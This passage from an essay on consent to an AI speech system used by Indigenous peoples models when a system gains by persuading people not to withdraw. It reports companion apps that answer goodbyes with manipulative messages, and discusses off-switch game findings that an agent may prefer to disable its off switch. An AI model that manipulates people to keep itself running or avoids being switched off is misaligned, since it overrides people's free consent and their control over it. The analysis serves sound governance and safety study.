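| Halt | Transcription stops, perhaps during a consultation | Immediately | Voice generation, and uses nobody depends on |
| Return to an earlier version | Transcription continues, perhaps with more errors | Immediately for the change, but the old version keeps running | Objections to one update |
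| Wind-down | Transcription continues while the clinic finds interpreters | After a delay | Withdrawal from the whole project |

Returning to an earlier version works only if someone still consents to that version. If the people object to version 3, the developer can go back to version 2, but if they withdraw from the whole project, they no longer consent to version 2 either. Going back also doesn't help a speaker who withdraws, because the developer trained the earlier versions on her recordings too. Old versions may also contain faults that have since been repaired, so the developer has to keep testing any version it might return to.

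A wind-down seems to break the hard constraint, because the service continues after consent has ended. The parties can avoid this by recording a separate permission in advance that covers only transcription at the clinic for six months after withdrawal. The people who gave this permission couldn't cancel it early, or it wouldn't protect the patients. Part of the consent would therefore be irrevocable for six months, a limited waiver like the two-year transcription guarantee.

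If the record doesn't permit the system to keep running after consent is withdrawn, the system should halt. The developer shouldn't choose the default after the people have withdrawn consent, since it would have an interest in keeping as much of the system running as possible.

### Persuasion and haste

Suppose a system gains 10 units in each period, and after each period there is a 10% chance that people withdraw consent and end the service. The service lasts 10 periods on average, so the expected total gain is 100 units. If the system uses 1 unit per period on persuasion and this cuts the chance of withdrawal to 2%, the service lasts 50 periods on average and gains 9 units in each, or 450 in all.

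More generally, let g be the system's gain per period, p the chance of withdrawal without persuasion, q the chance with it, and c the amount persuasion subtracts from g each period. Persuasion benefits the system if (g − c)/q is greater than g/p, which means that c must be less than g(1 − q/p). In the example, the system would benefit as long as persuasion used up less than 8 per period, or four-fifths of its gain.

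None of this breaks the hard constraint. The people still consent during the persuasion, so every action is in A(C_t) unless the agreement forbids that kind of persuasion. The constraint limits how the system responds to the current record, but not how the system influences the next one.

Some companies' products already use persuasion to keep people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps by having a language model play the users and say goodbye 1,200 times. The apps replied to 37% of these goodbyes with a manipulative message, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect. The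 messages also made people more inclined to stop using the app altogether.

Leaving a chat is a much smaller decision than withdrawing a people's consent. But the experiments show that people may stay for reasons other than being content.

The possibility of withdrawal can also give developers a reason to rush. Suppose a developer can sell a permanent licence to use the model for 40 now, or for 50 after three periods of testing. If consent were certain to last, testing first would be better. But if there is a 10% chance of withdrawal after each period, consent has only about a 73% chance of lasting through the tests. Waiting is then worth about 36 on average, so the developer does better by selling the untested model now.

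### Would an uncertain system accept withdrawal?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies when a robot has reason to let a human switch it off. The robot's goal is to serve the human, but it doesn't know exactly what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for her decision.

As an invented example, suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth -10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If she knows which case applies and chooses well, waiting is worth 6, because she stops the action when it would be bad for her. But if lightning switched the robot off 40% of the time, whether the action was good or bad, waiting would be worth only 1.2.

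In the persuasion example, the system gains 10 per period regardless of the people's opinion of the service, so a withdrawal is only an interruption. If the gain depended on what the people wanted, a withdrawal would be evidence that the service was doing harm, and manipulating the council would destroy that evidence.

This result assumes a robot that already tries to serve the human, and *Corrigibility Transformation* calls building one a difficult open problem. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to let her switch it off, while one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that an agent may prefer to disable its off switch if it can get the same information elsewhere. A speech system that could predict the council's answers from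 surveys might then have no reason to wait for the council.

Giving the human more information can reduce the robot's incentive to wait, according to a finding by Garber and colleagues cited in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). Continuing consent is a repeated decision, but *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves the repeated game for later work.

The off-switch game also gives a different reason for obedience than consent does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a lone toddler an off switch, because the toddler would use it badly. But Bethany's neighbour must keep off her lawn even when he can prove that she is mistaken about the gnome. A developer that obeyed a council only when it thought the council was choosing well would be treating the people like the toddler. A system's uncertainty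 may make it more willing to stop, but the people's right to withdraw consent can't depend on that uncertainty.

### When preferences can be changed

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an AI system can change what people want. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first one at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, it gets a higher total score by converting him once it plans at least three steps ahead.

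Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he had started as a believer and later changed his mind, the system would try to make him a believer again. Consent presents a similar choice. A(C_t) gives a system a reason to influence the people's current decision, while under A(C_0) the system ignores every later change of mind.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each one either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

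Shortening a system's planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the persuasion example, a system that plans three periods ahead gains 27.1 without persuasion and 26.5 with it. Over four periods, it gains 34.4 without persuasion and 34.9 with it. Limiting the system to three periods would therefore remove the incentive to persuade. But Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait brings immediate gains and loses users' trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead would avoid it.

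### Making persuasion unprofitable

An independent body could ask for consent in place of the developer and choose the wording and date. It would have to remove nearly all of the effect of persuasion, because persuasion at a cost of 1 per period is still worthwhile if it brings the chance of withdrawal below 9%. The body could keep the speech service from pleading with users during a vote, but it would find it harder to stop the developer from sponsoring a festival the month before.

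Some ways of making withdrawal less likely are welcome, such as repairing the recogniser's errors on elders' speech. The agreement should therefore restrict which means of influence are allowed. Anthropic wants Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence or giving sound arguments, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. A developer could accept the same rule for its staff and software.

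The developer could also stop rewarding the system for keeping consent. If the system is scored on its average gain per period instead of its total gain, it gets 10 without persuasion and 9 with it, so it no longer benefits from persuading.

Thorstad examines a stronger version by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid games without favouring longer games over shorter ones. In one example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. The agents choose each length equally often, even if the longer game offers far more coins, so they miss many coins they could have collected. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a "safety tax".

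A speech system that was indifferent to how long it ran would also have no reason to correct the faults that make people withdraw consent. The developer should therefore reward accuracy directly, using the recordings that the council holds back for testing. But this changes only the AI system's incentives, and a company that earns a fee for every year of consent still profits from persuading people not to withdraw.

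Irreversible steps need stricter consent. The agreement could allow such a step only if the people has specifically consented to it and maintained that consent for three periods in a row. In the licence example, the developer would then gain nothing by skipping the tests, because it would have to wait three periods anyway. The rule should cover publishing the weights, selling copies and using the model to train other models.

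The developer could still lobby the council during the wait, and useful steps would take longer. But this remedy is easier to enforce than the others, because an inspector only has to compare dates and doesn't need to know what motivated the system or the company.

### One hundred vetoes

Carroll and colleagues consider eight rules, one of which allows a system to act only if every version of a person, influenced or not, would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, the only option this rule permits is doing nothing. Requiring agreement from many peoples can similarly prevent a system from acting, even when nearly all of them approve.

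Suppose 100 peoples share one speech model, and each has a 99% chance of approving any given update, independently of the others. The chance that all of them approve it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the developer updates the model every month, the chance that all of them approve every update for a year is about 1 in 170,000.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the peoples decide independently. If all 100 followed the same engineer's advice, they might approve or refuse together, and an update would then pass 99% of the time. They could also disagree more often than the example assumes, and the last of the peoples to decide could demand concessions in return for not using its veto.

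Refusing an update is less disruptive than withdrawing consent, because the existing version keeps running. But the peoples that wanted the update still lose its benefits, which may include a repair that their own clinics need.

One reply is to give a veto only to the peoples an update seriously affects. If it seriously affects five peoples, it passes 95% of the time. Canadian law already grades the government's duty to consult in a similar way. JFK Law's *UNDRIP's Promise Deferred* (2026) explains that the depth of consultation depends on the strength of the rights a people asserts and how serious the harm could be.

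This reply works better for peoples affected by a system's use than for peoples whose recordings train it, because the second group may refuse even a harmless use. The developer also shouldn't decide which effects are serious, because each people it leaves out is one fewer that can refuse.

Updates that meet none of the agreed re-consent triggers could also pass without a vote. In the table, two updates a year meet a trigger, and each people still approves with probability 0.99.

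| Who decides | Updates put to a vote each year | Chance that all of them pass |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 peoples | 12 | About 1 in 170,000 |
| All 100 peoples | 2 | 13% |
| Five seriously affected peoples | 12 | 55% |
| Five seriously affected peoples | 2 | 90% |

The last figure is probably too optimistic. The updates that trigger a request for approval are the most controversial ones, so they would be less likely to be approved than routine updates. If each of the five peoples had a 90% chance of approving each update, both updates would pass only 35% of the time.

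Local versions avoid the need for unanimity. If each people has its own version, about 99 of the 100 receive any given update, and the one that refuses keeps its current version. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) shows that an operator can create several versions of a model from a single training run by switching modules off. These versions performed much like a model trained without the data for the missing modules. *FlexOlmo* grew from four modules to eight without retraining the original four, so a people could also join later.

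But local versions diverge over time. With monthly updates, about 11 of the 100 peoples would refuse at least one in the first year, and the developer would have to keep maintaining and testing their older versions. A change to the part of the model that all versions share could again need everyone's approval, unless the developer kept the old part running for those who refused.

Local versions are still the best reply where the technology allows them, because each people keeps its veto without being able to block another's service. The other replies are more useful for the parts of the system that peoples share.

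### Absolute or very strong?

A defeasible constraint normally holds but can be overridden by a sufficiently serious reason. The main argument against making consent defeasible is that somebody has to judge the reasons. The developer usually knows the most about the benefits of continuing, but it also profits from them. Under a hard constraint, its estimate of those benefits doesn't matter, so it gains nothing by exaggerating them.

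Anthropic gives a similar argument for its own hard constraints. It accepts that they will sometimes lead Claude to act wrongly, because it values reliability more. It also thinks a persuasive case for crossing one should make Claude more suspicious. However, it reserves hard constraints for flagrant cases where the potential harm is extreme, and leaves unclear cases to judgment. Many disputes about consent are unclear, such as whether an update falls within an agreed purpose. A hard constraint can't resolve such a dispute, but it can require the developer to wait until someone resolves it.

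The argument for a constraint that can be overridden is strongest in emergencies. Suppose the people withdraws its consent, the wind-down ends, and a year later an earthquake cuts off several villages. Rescuers who don't speak the language receive hundreds of calls, and nobody can reach the council. An old copy of the recogniser could save lives. Few people would want the software to refuse to run because the record contained no consent.

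Courts have generally been reluctant to treat a people's consent as absolute. Mondaq's *Recent Indigenous Rights Cases Relevant To Major Project Development* describes a 2025 case about a nuclear waste site and the standard of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). Canada's Federal Court held that "the FPIC standard is not a veto" but required deep consultation aimed at agreement. The Federal Court of Appeal overturned the decision in October 2026, holding that the nuclear regulator didn't have to apply the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples when judging whether consultation had been adequate. According to Torys' *Kebaowek* (2026), Canada's Supreme Court is expected to hear a related case in 2027.

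The two positions are easier to reconcile if different parties apply them. The AI system and its developer should always obey the record, without weighing benefits against it. A court, or an independent person named in the agreement, could add a temporary emergency permission to the record, which the system would then follow. The permission might last 72 hours, cover only transcription for the rescue, and end earlier if the council objected.

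This arrangement could fail if the rescuers couldn't reach the court or the independent person either. The parties could reduce that risk by naming several people, or by agreeing beforehand that a declared disaster activates the permission. An emergency exception is hard to justify for voice generation, new training and sales, because waiting for consent will rarely lead to a death.

As with the wind-down, an emergency permission wouldn't override the rights of a speaker who had withdrawn. If the old recogniser still contained her personal data, the rescuers would need another legal basis, such as protecting someone's life.
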